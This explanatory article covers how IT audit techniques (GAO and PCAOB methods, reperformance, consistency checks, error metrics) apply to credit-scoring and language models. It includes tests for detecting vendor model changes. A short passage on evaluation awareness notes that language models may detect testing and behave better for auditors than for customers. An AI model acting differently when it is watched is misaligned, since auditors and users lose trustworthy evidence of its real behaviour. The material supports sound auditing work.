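# Applying IT audit techniques to AI systems, including adversarial testing and consistency checks

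## What IT auditors do, and the case for using their methods on AI

An IT audit is an independent examination of a computer system, and of the controls around it, against stated criteria. The practice dates from the mid-1960s, when businesses were moving their work onto computers, and now covers payroll systems, tax registers and bank payment software. A control is anything an organisation puts in place to prevent an error or abuse, or to catch it in time, such as a password, a second signature or a line of code that blocks payments above a limit. The audit ends with a report that gives readers a degree of confidence, called assurance, that the system meets the criteria.

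Many organisations now also rely on systems whose decision rules no programmer wrote. A lender may score applicants with a model fitted to past loans, and a company may use a language model to answer its customers. Some auditors hold that IT audit techniques, with some adaptation, work on these systems too. Whether they are right depends on what the techniques are and what an auditor must assume to draw conclusions from them.

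### How an IT audit runs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, publishes a manual for this work, the Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual (FISCAM). *FISCAM* (2026) divides an audit into three phases: planning, testing and reporting. In a hypothetical example, a public agency pays its suppliers through a payment application, and its policy requires a second official to approve every payment above EUR 10,000.

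Planning starts with the scope. The auditor asks what the audit is supposed to find out, then which business processes matter for that, and finally which computer systems those processes run on. Here the scope includes the payment application, the supplier database and the link to the bank, but not the agency's website.

The auditor then needs audit criteria, which are the requirements for judging the system. They may come from a statute, a contract, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy. GAO says they should be relevant, reliable, objective, understandable and complete in all significant respects. A rule requiring two approvals for payments above EUR 10,000 would qualify, but "payments should be responsible" would not, because two auditors could reasonably interpret it differently.

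Once the auditor has the criteria, they analyse what could go wrong in a way that matters, and how likely it is that the agency's controls will neither prevent it nor catch it in time. The auditor uses this analysis to decide where to focus and to write a work programme (GAO calls it a detailed test plan), which specifies the tests for each part of the system, when to run them, and on how many items.

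The auditor then runs tests and reports the findings. In GAO's scheme, a finding has four elements: the criterion, the condition the auditor found, its cause and its effect. At the invented agency, the auditor might report that policy requires two approvals (criterion), that fourteen large payments went out in March with only one (condition), that a software update had switched the check off (cause), and that the agency cannot show those payments were legitimate (effect).

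Controls come in several kinds. An official who reviews a computer-generated list of large payments performs a user control. The block inside the payment software is an application control, which auditors also call an automated control because the software performs it the same way each time. Both kinds, like every application, depend on general controls over access, program changes and computer operations.

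GAO has auditors assess the design, implementation and operation of each control separately. A control is well designed if it could achieve its purpose when it works as intended. It is implemented if it exists and the organisation has put it into use. It operates effectively if it worked at the relevant times and consistently over the period under audit. A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the agency's limit applies to single payments, a clerk can avoid the second approval by splitting an invoice for EUR 18,000 into two payments of EUR 9,000. This is a design fault, because it remains however reliably the software enforces the rule. When the update switched the check off in March, the control stopped operating, and an auditor would not have discovered this by reading the policy.

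Some kinds of test also give stronger evidence than others. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States, ranks them in *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing the controls behind financial statements. Asking staff how a control works gives the weakest evidence, and the PCAOB does not accept it as sufficient alone. Watching staff at work gives stronger evidence, and inspecting documents gives stronger evidence still. Reperformance, where the auditor reruns the control to see whether the result is the same, gives the strongest. Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin through the organisation's systems to the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff.

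An auditor can also skip the controls and examine the system's output, which is called substantive testing. For example, the auditor might draw sixty payments from last year and check each against the invoice, the contract and the delivery note. This gives direct evidence, but only about those sixty payments. Evidence about a control is indirect but covers more transactions. If the approval check ran unaltered all year, every payment above the limit had its two approvals, including those nobody looked at. Where the evidence shows that controls work well, PCAOB rules ordinarily allow the auditor to do less substantive testing.

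### Learned models, language models and agents

A programmer wrote the rule in the payment application, and the auditor can read it. A learned model is a program whose decision logic comes from data. Its developers choose a type of model and a set of past cases with known results, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those results as closely as possible. For many such models, nobody can tell from these numbers why one applicant passed and another failed. People call such a model a black box, and black-box testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs.

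A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions, writes code or follows instructions. It accepts free text, so no one can list all its possible inputs. Most products also choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

An AI agent is a model, now usually a language model, that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code, search files or send messages. An auditor of an agent has to judge a whole chain of actions, where each action changes the conditions for the next.

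The distinction between design and operation still applies to a learned model, but the design takes a different form. The design of the approval check is the written rule. For a learned model, an auditor can read only the decisions people made about what to predict, which data to use, and what to count as success. The logic that sorts the applicants appears only after training, and retraining may change it. So an auditor can find all those decisions sensible and still not know what the model will do with a particular applicant.

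### The argument for starting now

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, written by practitioners at the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, makes the case for going ahead anyway. One of the practitioners is Frank van Praat, a partner for IT assurance and responsible AI. His Compact author profile, *Frank van Praat MA MSc RE*, dates the article to September 2025.

Van Praat and his co-authors see two reasons why their colleagues hesitate to audit AI. Black-box models are hard to understand and fit badly into existing audit frameworks, and auditors believe there is no clear standard for AI audits. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, but when the article appeared, auditors were still waiting for the harmonised standard on how to assess them. The newest international standard covered how an organisation manages AI rather than individual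 systems.

The article argues that unclear standards should not keep auditors out of the field. Auditors can already use practical techniques by drawing on their general IT audit experience, professional judgement and some creativity. The article names two such techniques, adversarial testing (a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail) and checks on whether outputs stay consistent across different scenarios. The audit still runs from scope and criteria through risk analysis and work programme to testing and report, but the criteria may now include fairness and explainability, and the testing has to deal with outputs that involve probabilities.

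An auditor who cannot see how a model reaches its decisions can still examine those decisions and the organisation that built the model. The article therefore divides audit procedures into qualitative and quantitative, a distinction it adapts from Algorithm Audit, a European platform for AI standards and bias testing.

Auditors use qualitative procedures to examine the control environment, which is how the organisation develops, governs and monitors the system. They review AI policies and responsibilities, inspect development documents and risk assessments, test controls over data, access and changes, and review the code at a high level to see whether programmers followed their own standards. They use quantitative procedures to examine the system's behaviour, by testing predictions on selected data, rerunning training or scoring, trying unusual or hostile inputs, and building a reference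 model for comparison.

In this scheme, counting the model updates that lacked an approval is qualitative work, even though it produces a number, because it examines a control. The scheme's division is close to the older one between testing controls and testing outputs.

### SmartLoan-App

Van Praat and his co-authors illustrate the approach with a fictional lender, SmartLoan, and its credit-scoring system, SmartLoan-App. The app takes in an applicant's income, recurring expenses such as rent or mortgage payments, payment behaviour and debts. It tries to verify these details against open sources and paid data providers. A model trained on past applicants' records then predicts how likely the applicant is to repay on time, and the app turns this prediction into a risk score.

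Using the score and a threshold, the app automatically approves or rejects some applicants and flags the rest for manual review by SmartLoan's staff. (A single threshold separates only two groups, so in practice the app would need a second one, with the manual cases between the two, or some further rule.) The app also uses the score to set the interest rate.

The model is too opaque for an ordinary explanation, so the app gives applicants counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, the app would have approved the loan if monthly income had been EUR 500 higher or the mortgage EUR 50,000 lower. Each explanation is therefore also a prediction about what the app would do with a slightly different application.

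The AI Act classifies scoring the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. SmartLoan both develops and uses the system, so it has the duties of both roles. The article's audit uses three selected criteria, each with a qualitative and a quantitative procedure.

| Criterion | Procedure on the control environment | Procedure on the system or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Check for formal fairness policies, such as guidelines for inclusive training data and records of steps against bias | Compare approval rates between groups, for example by gender or age |
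| Reliability | Inspect the monitoring logs, including error rates and thresholds for detecting drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance) | Resubmit past applications and compare scores and decisions with the originals; calculate a sample by hand |
| Security | Test access controls, encryption and the separation of user roles; perform adversarial testing | Examine about five to ten data-handling operations for correct encryption and masking |

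For the fairness comparison, the article suggests the statistical parity difference, which is the share of applicants approved in one group minus the share approved in another. If SmartLoan-App approved 62 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, the difference would be 7 percentage points. Auditors would use the criteria to judge whether that is too large, but the article sets no limit.

Adversarial testing and checks for consistency across scenarios are the two techniques the article recommends most prominently, but its example develops them least. Adversarial testing gets one sentence, under the qualitative procedure for security, although the article elsewhere classes it as quantitative. The article does not specify who the attacker is, what inputs to try or what would count as a failure. The example checks consistency across scenarios by rerunning old applications with the same data,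 which tests only repeatability because the scenario never changes.

SmartLoan-App does not exist and nobody ran the tests, so the example shows how an auditor might organise the work but not what an audit would find. It therefore does not support the stronger conclusion that Van Praat and his co-authors draw from it, that auditors can audit complex, high-risk systems effectively.

### Where the procedures come from

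For its procedures Compact refers to an earlier textbook chapter by Boer, de Beer and van Praat, published in 2023. The chapter takes five kinds of test from the ordinary IT audit and fits them to learned models:

- Inspection: the auditor reads the development records, from the definition of success to the settings of the model and the results of its validation.
- Reperformance: the auditor repeats steps the developers took, for example training on the same data with the same settings, and looks for the same model with the same performance.
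- Code review: the auditor reads the code, above all custom scripts and uncommon libraries, and never relies on this test alone.
- Independent testing: the auditor runs the model on a data set that the auditor has put together.
- Replication: the auditor builds a similar or simpler reference model and compares its performance with that of the model under audit.

The 2023 chapter and the 2025 article use "independent testing" to mean different things. The chapter calls for a data set representative of the data behind the model, while the article calls for novel or adversarial inputs. A representative set lets the auditor estimate how often the model errs on ordinary cases. Adversarial inputs can show that a failure exists, but not how often customers will encounter it. Readers can't interpret the result of "independent testing" unless the auditor says which kind was done.

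KPMG sells this work, and van Praat is the contact person on *AI Assurance*, its page for prospective clients in the Netherlands. The firm offers to assess an organisation's handling of AI or a particular system, help clients design the measures they need, and check beforehand whether those measures would withstand an external audit. His co-author Léon de Beer has a leading role in developing the firm's AI audit methods, according to his KPMG staff profile, *Léon de Beer*. KPMG therefore gains when clients decide not to wait for standards. The argument could still be right, but this is a reason to look for support outside the firm, particularly as the article contains no results from a real audit.

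GAO describes its method as technology neutral and intends auditors to apply it without modification to a wide variety of systems, which gives some support to the claim that the audit's framework carries over to AI. The objectives within that framework carry over less well. GAO's user and application controls are meant to ensure completeness, accuracy and validity, which means that the records include every transaction they should, that the data are right, and that each recorded transaction really happened. SmartLoan-App could meet all three objectives for an applicant, with every figure recorded correctly and the rejection logged properly, and its score could still be a poor prediction or the result of a bias in the old loans.

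The lack of standards also matters more than the article's main argument suggests. A standard not only authorises an auditor to begin but also fixes how much evidence is enough, so that two auditors who see the same system reach the same verdict. Van Praat and his co-authors accept this. They hope future standards will define sufficient evidence for probabilistic systems, and until then they advise auditors to draw on recognised frameworks and be open about how they chose their criteria. The article therefore makes a good case that auditors can do useful testing today, but a much weaker case that the tests support a conclusion about how the system behaves.

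### From test results to a conclusion about behaviour

Suppose an auditor resubmits 200 old applications to SmartLoan-App, adds 100 that she composed herself, and finds nothing wrong. What may she conclude about the app's other decisions? The article does not spell out the steps. A reconstruction of the inference needs four premises:

1. A result holds for later runs.
2. The auditor can tell a wrong output from a right one.
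3. The cases tested support a conclusion about cases not tested.
4. The system behaves under test as it does in use.

The agency's approval check satisfies all four almost automatically, which may be why auditors of ordinary software seldom have to state them. The code will give the same answer tomorrow unless somebody changes it, and program change controls exist to prevent unnoticed changes. Auditors can use the written policy to determine whether an output is right. One comparison in the code handles every amount above EUR 10,000, so a test with EUR 12,000 also covers EUR 50,000. The code makes that comparison the same way whether a clerk or an auditor enters the payment.

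An auditor of a learned model has to justify each premise. SmartLoan may retrain the model on newer loans, and the auditor's results would then describe a model no longer in use. Van Praat and his co-authors advise auditors to report only whether the system met the criteria at the time of assessment, because no test guarantees future behaviour. But even this limited statement covers more than the runs the auditor observed, since it must also hold for someone who applied an hour later.

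Correct decisions are even harder to tell from incorrect ones when there is no written rule for who deserves a loan. The 2023 chapter acknowledges this, noting that an organisation that already had the correct answers would not need the model. It also warns that an auditor who does not understand how inputs lead to outputs can hardly judge whether a sample is representative. Neither caution appears in the article's list of quantitative procedures.

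The premises also matter more when the auditor finds no failures than when she finds one. According to PCAOB guidance, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. The same is true here. If the app approves one application and rejects another that differs only in the applicant's gender, and the auditor's criteria forbid such a difference, she can report a failure without generalising from it. But a clean result on all 300 applications is of little use to SmartLoan's customers unless it also holds for applications she didn't test.

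An app can behave differently under test than in use for ordinary reasons. The auditor may receive a copy that contains last quarter's model, or one without the live connection to the data providers that verify incomes. Language models and agents, unlike payment software, may also be able to detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better with the auditor than with customers, more tests of the same kind will only produce more of the good behaviour.

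## Rerunning the system: when one test is enough and when it is not

If an auditor enters a payment of EUR 12,000 and the agency's approval check stops it, she does not need to enter it again. She would learn nothing new from a second run unless somebody had changed the software. With a learned model, whether one run is enough depends on how the organisation runs and updates it.

### The rule for ordinary software

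PCAOB rules extend this reasoning from one run to the next year's audit. Under a strategy called benchmarking, an auditor who tested a fully automated control in an earlier year may rely on that test, the baseline, without repeating it. The justification is that such controls generally do not break down through human failure. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 change paragraph .09 of the standard and add a paragraph .99, so the benchmarking paragraphs, B28 to B33, keep their present wording. The auditor works through four steps:

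1. She tests the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and she keeps testing them after the baseline year.
2. She verifies that the control has not changed since the baseline. A report of the dates on which the organisation compiled its current programs (turned the programmers' text into running software) can serve as evidence. How much more she needs depends partly on the strength of the change controls.
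3. She considers the files, tables, data and parameters that the control relies on. An automated interest calculation, for example, can go wrong because somebody altered the rate table, even if nobody touched the code.
4. She renews the baseline after a time. The PCAOB sets no fixed period, but tells auditors to consider the consequences of an error and whether the business has changed. A control designed for positive amounts stops being effective once negative amounts start to appear in the file.

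The rule covers controls over financial reporting, so an auditor of a credit-scoring app or a chatbot can use it only by analogy. The analogy is good because its conditions describe what must stay the same for an old test result to still hold.

### Three systems under the rule

Suppose SmartLoan trains its credit-scoring model once and uses it unchanged for a year. A second lender retrains its model every month. A third company answers customers with a language model, and its software sends prompts and receives text through a vendor's API (application programming interface).

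| Condition | Fixed credit-scoring model | Model retrained monthly | Language model behind a vendor's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective general controls | The auditor tests them at the lender | The same, but they must also cover each retraining | Many of them operate at the vendor |
| Unchanged program | The auditor compares the model file with the baseline copy | Fails at each retraining | The customer has no file to compare |
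| Intact tables and parameters | The auditor checks thresholds and input tables | Thresholds may stay the same, but the model's numbers do not | The customer can check its own prompts and documents, but not the vendor's settings |
| Renewed baseline | Periodically, and when the applicants change | With every new version | After every known change, and at short intervals |

The fixed model can qualify, but compilation dates are poor evidence for it. A learned model's logic is stored in a file of numbers, which someone can replace without recompiling the program that loads it. The auditor can instead compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that in practice changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the baseline hash. Matching hashes show that the model is the same for every possible application, which 200 matching reruns cannot show. Reruns are still useful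 because they also test the code that prepares the inputs and applies the thresholds.

Even a fixed model eventually needs a new baseline. If SmartLoan trained its model on salaried borrowers and now receives many applications from freelancers, the model will score them just as it would have a year ago. The old test still describes the model's behaviour, but it may no longer show that the behaviour is acceptable.

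January's results for the retrained model are weak evidence of how the version that goes live in February will behave. The auditor can test every new version, or limit the baseline to the parts that stay fixed, such as the code that compares a score with the threshold. She can also examine how the lender approves new versions, which is part of change management.

A vendor can change a hosted language model at any time without the customer installing anything. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor gives customers no access to the source code. A hosted model is easy to mistake for this kind of software because customers can't change it either.

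PCAOB rules treat services of this kind separately. The auditor may rely on a report by the vendor's own auditor only if that auditor tested whether the controls worked and reported the results, because a report on only the design of the controls is not evidence that they worked. If much time has passed since the period the report covers, the auditor must ask what has changed and may need further evidence. For a language model, a useful report would have to cover changes to the model and to the software that runs it, not just passwords and data storage.

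### Rerunning a decision and rerunning the training

Reperformance can mean two different things for a learned model. One is rerunning a decision, where the auditor submits a stored application to the current system and compares the new score with the logged one. A match shows that the system still produces that score and that the lender kept enough information to reconstruct it. A mismatch may mean that someone replaced the model or changed a table, or that an outside data provider now reports a different income for the applicant. The auditor therefore needs the provider's original reply.

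To rerun the training, the auditor uses the developers' data, code and settings to produce the model again. If the result matches the model in use, she has evidence that the documented data and settings produced it. Rerunning decisions cannot show this. If a developer left awkward cases out of the training data without recording it, rerunning decisions would still give identical scores, but training on the documented data would probably give a different model.

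Two properly conducted training runs can also produce slightly different models, because many training procedures start from random numbers or process the cases in random order. Recording and reusing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random sequence, removes much of this variation. Otherwise the auditor has to decide beforehand how much difference to accept. She might require, for example, that the two models reach the same decision for at least 990 of 1,000 past applicants, and then check whether the applicants who received different decisions belong to one group.

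A lender can often retrain a credit-scoring model for an auditor in a reasonable time. Retraining a large commercial language model for an audit is not realistic, because it costs too much and vendors generally do not hand over the training data. For these models, auditors carry out reperformance by rerunning prompts.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ as the score of token $i$ and $T$ as a setting called the temperature, the probability is:

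$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73 per cent at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at temperature 0.5. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

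A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to always choose the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. When two tokens are almost tied, the change can swap their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

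A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but neither a customer nor an auditor can control what other customers send at the same moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation does not come from the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, as an older explanation held, because the calculations that normally produce a language model's output do not depend on that order.

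To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It received 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculation routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

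That experiment used one prompt and one model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs on two smaller models. At temperature 0, about 24 per cent of gpt-4o-mini's runs gave distinct outputs, against 9 per cent for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. These figures count differences in wording, and an auditor would not care about many of them, just as an auditor would not care whether an answer said "Queens" or "New York City" when both were correct.

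Other differences do affect results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test questions could vary by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured the variation in token probabilities on several types of hardware, attributes differences between models' test scores more to the models themselves than to this numerical noise. An auditor who runs the test set only once still doesn't know how much the accuracy figure would change on another run. She should repeat the whole set and compare the decisions or facts in the answers rather than the exact wording.

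*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed controls only the random draw of tokens. Removing the numerical effects requires software that is insensitive to batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode in SGLang, a program for running language models, so organisations that host their own models can use it. Deterministic modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. If the client turns on such a mode only for the audit, the auditor gets repeatable answers from a configuration that customers do not use.

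### Whether it is still the same model

Differences between runs may also mean that the vendor has changed something. Many vendors offer endpoints (addresses customers send requests to) with a fixed version name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to check that the model behind the name stays the same, although regulators who assess a system only once assume that it does.

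A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. It also cites faults that year in Anthropic's infrastructure, which degraded answers from its Claude models. These faults went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who checked only the version name would have missed these changes.

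Researchers have developed cheap ways to detect such changes. The 2025 method sends a single letter to the model and records the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These values vary between requests, so the method compares averages over several. Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected nine likely changes at Fireworks' 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 at Chutes' 71 endpoints, a rate of 0.8. The method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

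The 2026 method needs only text and exploits the near-ties that make reruns diverge. At the lowest temperature, it looks for prompts for which the model's first token varies between two options. Even a slight change to the model can break such a tie and shift the pattern of replies. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, so monitoring can continue after a change without a search for new ones.

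Such an alarm can partly replace the compilation dates that a vendor does not provide. The auditor tests the chatbot thoroughly once, starts the monitoring the same day, and tests again if the alarm goes off. A silent alarm is weaker evidence of an unchanged model than a matching hash, because every method in the 2025 experiments had difficulty detecting a common form of light retraining.

Monitoring shows whether an endpoint has changed since the baseline, but not whether it served the advertised model in the first place. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, or a quantised one, which stores its numbers with less precision. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the available ways to catch this:

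- Text classifiers told quantised models from the originals about half the time, no better than guessing.
- Asking the model what it was revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could make it give a false name.
- Standard test questions barely separated the versions. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and its quantised version 77.8 per cent.
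- A statistical comparison of outputs became useless when the provider sent only 20 per cent of requests to the substitute.

Comparing outputs for exact matches can falsely implicate a provider. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers at temperature 0 and ran the same models themselves, and the outputs never matched exactly. Ordinary technical differences could explain the mismatches, so they don't prove that a provider substituted a different model. Comparing log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but it requires a copy of the genuine model and a provider that discloses the values.

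Newer work has made substitution easier to detect when the advertised model's weights are public. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for differences that affect all replies, such as an undisclosed temperature setting, then counts the replies that are still very unusual. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10 per cent of them, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent at each of 26 honest endpoints. In one setting, however, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method never detected it when it answered 10 per cent of requests and did so only 7 per cent of the time when it answered a quarter. The company created these mixtures itself,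 so the results do not show how often real providers substitute models.

A provider could also evade these tests by recognising likely test prompts and sending those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. They see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which code and model ran there. In their trial, this protection reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when the server was handling 64 requests at once. However, the provider has to install and offer it, and the auditor has to trust the chip manufacturer.

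### How many reruns, and what to record

Suppose the company's chatbot gives a customer the wrong cancellation deadline in 5 per cent of runs of the same prompt. A single test has a 95 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all come out clean is $0.95^n$. This is 5.1 per cent for 58 runs and 4.8 per cent for 59, so the auditor needs 59 clean runs to reject a fault rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. (Other fault rates need other numbers, which depend on the same calculation.)

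This test could easily miss a rarer fault. If the eight runs in 1,000 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" had been errors, 59 runs would have missed them about 62 per cent of the time. The 59 runs also cover only one prompt, on one version of the system with one set of settings.

The auditor also needs to keep the runs independent. If the software stores its first answer and returns it again, 59 requests amount to one run. If she sends all 59 within a quiet minute at night, she learns little about the answers customers get when the server is busy. She should turn off caching, unless customers also get stored answers, and spread the runs over different times of day.

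None of these runs can serve as a baseline unless someone can later reconstruct what the auditor tested. For a language model, she should record:

- the provider, endpoint, exact model version, and date and time of each run;
- the temperature, length limit, seed and any other settings;
- the complete prompt, including system instructions and earlier messages;
- the text of any documents that the system retrieved and added to the prompt, because a later edit to a document changes the input even if the customer's question stays the same;
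- the complete output, and any version codes returned with it.

OpenAI returns a system fingerprint, a code that *Stochastic CHAOS* describes as a way to track changes in the service. For a credit-scoring model, the auditor should keep the hash of the model file, the software versions, the thresholds, and the applicant's data exactly as the model received them.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Van Praat et al. in Compact advise auditors to rerun SmartLoan-App and also to recalculate a sample of its results by hand, using the same business rules and thresholds.

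This works well for the part of the app that a programmer wrote. If the policy approves every score of 620 or more, an auditor who sees a score of 635 can tell without using the software that the app should have approved the loan. She can check an interest rate the same way if it comes from a table.

The score of 635 is different because no business rule determines what it should have been. If the model is a simple weighted sum, the auditor can recalculate the score by hand, which would reveal a programming error or the wrong model file. For a more complex model, she would need a second program. In either case she uses the weights that the model learned, so she reproduces any mistake in them. If SmartLoan's old loan records led the model to underrate applicants with irregular incomes, a freelancer who should have scored 635 might get 580 from the app, from every rerun and from the auditor's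 own calculation.

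## Deciding whether an output is wrong

SmartLoan-App gives a freelancer a score of 580, and the auditor has to decide whether that is an error. Software testers use a test oracle to decide whether an output is right. For the agency's approval check, the oracle is the written policy. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes the traditional form, in which the tester compares each result with an expected result. The expected results may come from a second program, called a reference program.

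Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists to check its output, or if working out the right answer would take an impractical amount of effort. An example is a program that calculates a mathematical constant to more digits than anyone has calculated before.

Weyuker also observed that testers can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a site about software testing, gives the example of the cosine function, whose value always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 is wrong. Similarly, a repayment probability of 130 per cent would be wrong for any applicant. But a score of 580 is possible, so the auditor needs another way to judge it. Consistency checks take Weyuker's idea further by comparing the outputs for related inputs.

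### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The 2023 chapter by Boer, de Beer and van Praat gives two examples of how hard it can be to tell whether a learned model's output is wrong. If a bank predicts the probability of default on a 30-year mortgage, it takes 30 years to validate the prediction. Some borrowers default early, but the bank can't be sure that a loan was good until the end of its term. If an employer uses a model to select job applicants, it never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

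When a prediction is a probability, even a known outcome gives little evidence of whether that single prediction was wrong. If a model gives a borrower a 10 per cent chance of default and she defaults, the model may still have been right. The auditor can only check such predictions in groups. Among 1,000 borrowers given a 10 per cent chance, about 100 should default.

Auditors therefore commonly use a labelled test set, a collection of past cases that the developers did not use for training and whose outcomes are recorded. At SmartLoan, the auditor could run the applications for 2,000 old loans through the app and compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes. This gives her an error rate for cases like those in the set.

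The set has gaps, however, because SmartLoan has repayment records only for people who got a loan. If the app wrongly rejects many freelancers, those errors won't appear in the records. The lender could fill the gap by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would lose money on some of them.

The auditor must also check what the labels record. To avoid a long wait, a lender may label a loan as bad if the borrower falls behind in the first year. The test then measures how well the model predicts early arrears, which may differ from eventual default. If the label is a loan officer's old decision, the test measures agreement with that officer, and a model that has learned the officer's prejudices will score well.

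### Choosing which errors count

An auditor with good labels still has to decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable. The 2023 chapter illustrates this with a public body that handles child benefit applications. The body processes 95 per cent automatically and investigates the other 5 per cent by hand. A model trained on the results of earlier investigations selects the applications that look most likely to break the rules.

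The body measures the model with an F1 score, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of selected applications that really were noncompliant. Recall is the share of all noncompliant applications that the model selected. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

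Here $TP$ is the number of noncompliant applications the model selected, $FP$ the number of compliant ones it selected by mistake, and $FN$ the number of noncompliant ones it missed. The body decided before development that a score of 0.9 would be acceptable. It took this figure from a quick search of the scores in other projects and gave no argument for it. The model clearly exceeded 0.9.

The formula treats a wrongly selected parent and a missed case as equally bad. To see what this can hide, take two invented models that each face 200 noncompliant applications:

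| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompliant applications selected | 171 | 198 |
| Noncompliant applications missed | 29 | 2 |
| Compliant applications selected by mistake | 9 | 42 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Recall | 0.855 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models just reach 0.9, but Model B subjects more than four times as many honest parents to an investigation. The body in the example has few investigators and fears accusations of unfair selection, so it should care more about precision than recall. The chapter suggests using a structured game to ask staff how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other. If they would accept five missed cases to avoid one wrongful selection, each wrongful selection counts as five missed cases, which gives a weighted error total of 74 for Model A (5 × 9 + 29) and 212 for Model B (5 × 42 + 2). A weighted F-score can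 reflect such a preference.

Scores from other projects are also a poor guide because F1 depends on how common noncompliance is. A model that catches 90 per cent of noncompliant applications and wrongly selects 1 per cent of the others has an F1 of 0.90 if 1,000 of 10,000 applications are noncompliant, but 0.62 if only 100 are.

Recall is also hard to measure because the body investigates few of the applications that the model does not select. Suppose the model selects 200 of 4,000 applications and investigators find that 180 are noncompliant. If the body counts only the cases it knows about, recall is 100 per cent and F1 is 0.95. An auditor could have staff investigate a random 200 of the remaining 3,800. If they find four noncompliant applications, she can estimate that the model missed about 76 in total, although an estimate based on four cases is rough. Recall then falls to about 70 per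 cent and F1 to 0.79, well below the body's limit. The chapter recommends such random sampling but warns that its cost may defeat the purpose of using the model.

F1 also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. In the chapter's example, child benefit usually goes to the household where the mother lives, and the old data may be biased against single fathers. The auditor would have to calculate the error rates for single fathers separately and would need a criterion for what difference is too large.

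### Expert panels and reference models

If labels are missing or doubtful, the auditor can ask people to supply them. The 2023 chapter describes a "golden standard" set for the public body, for which several employees assess the same applications and spend far more time on each than usual. Such a set can reveal errors in the old labels as well as in the model. The auditor can also use it to compare the model fairly with the ordinary manual process, by measuring both against the same set.

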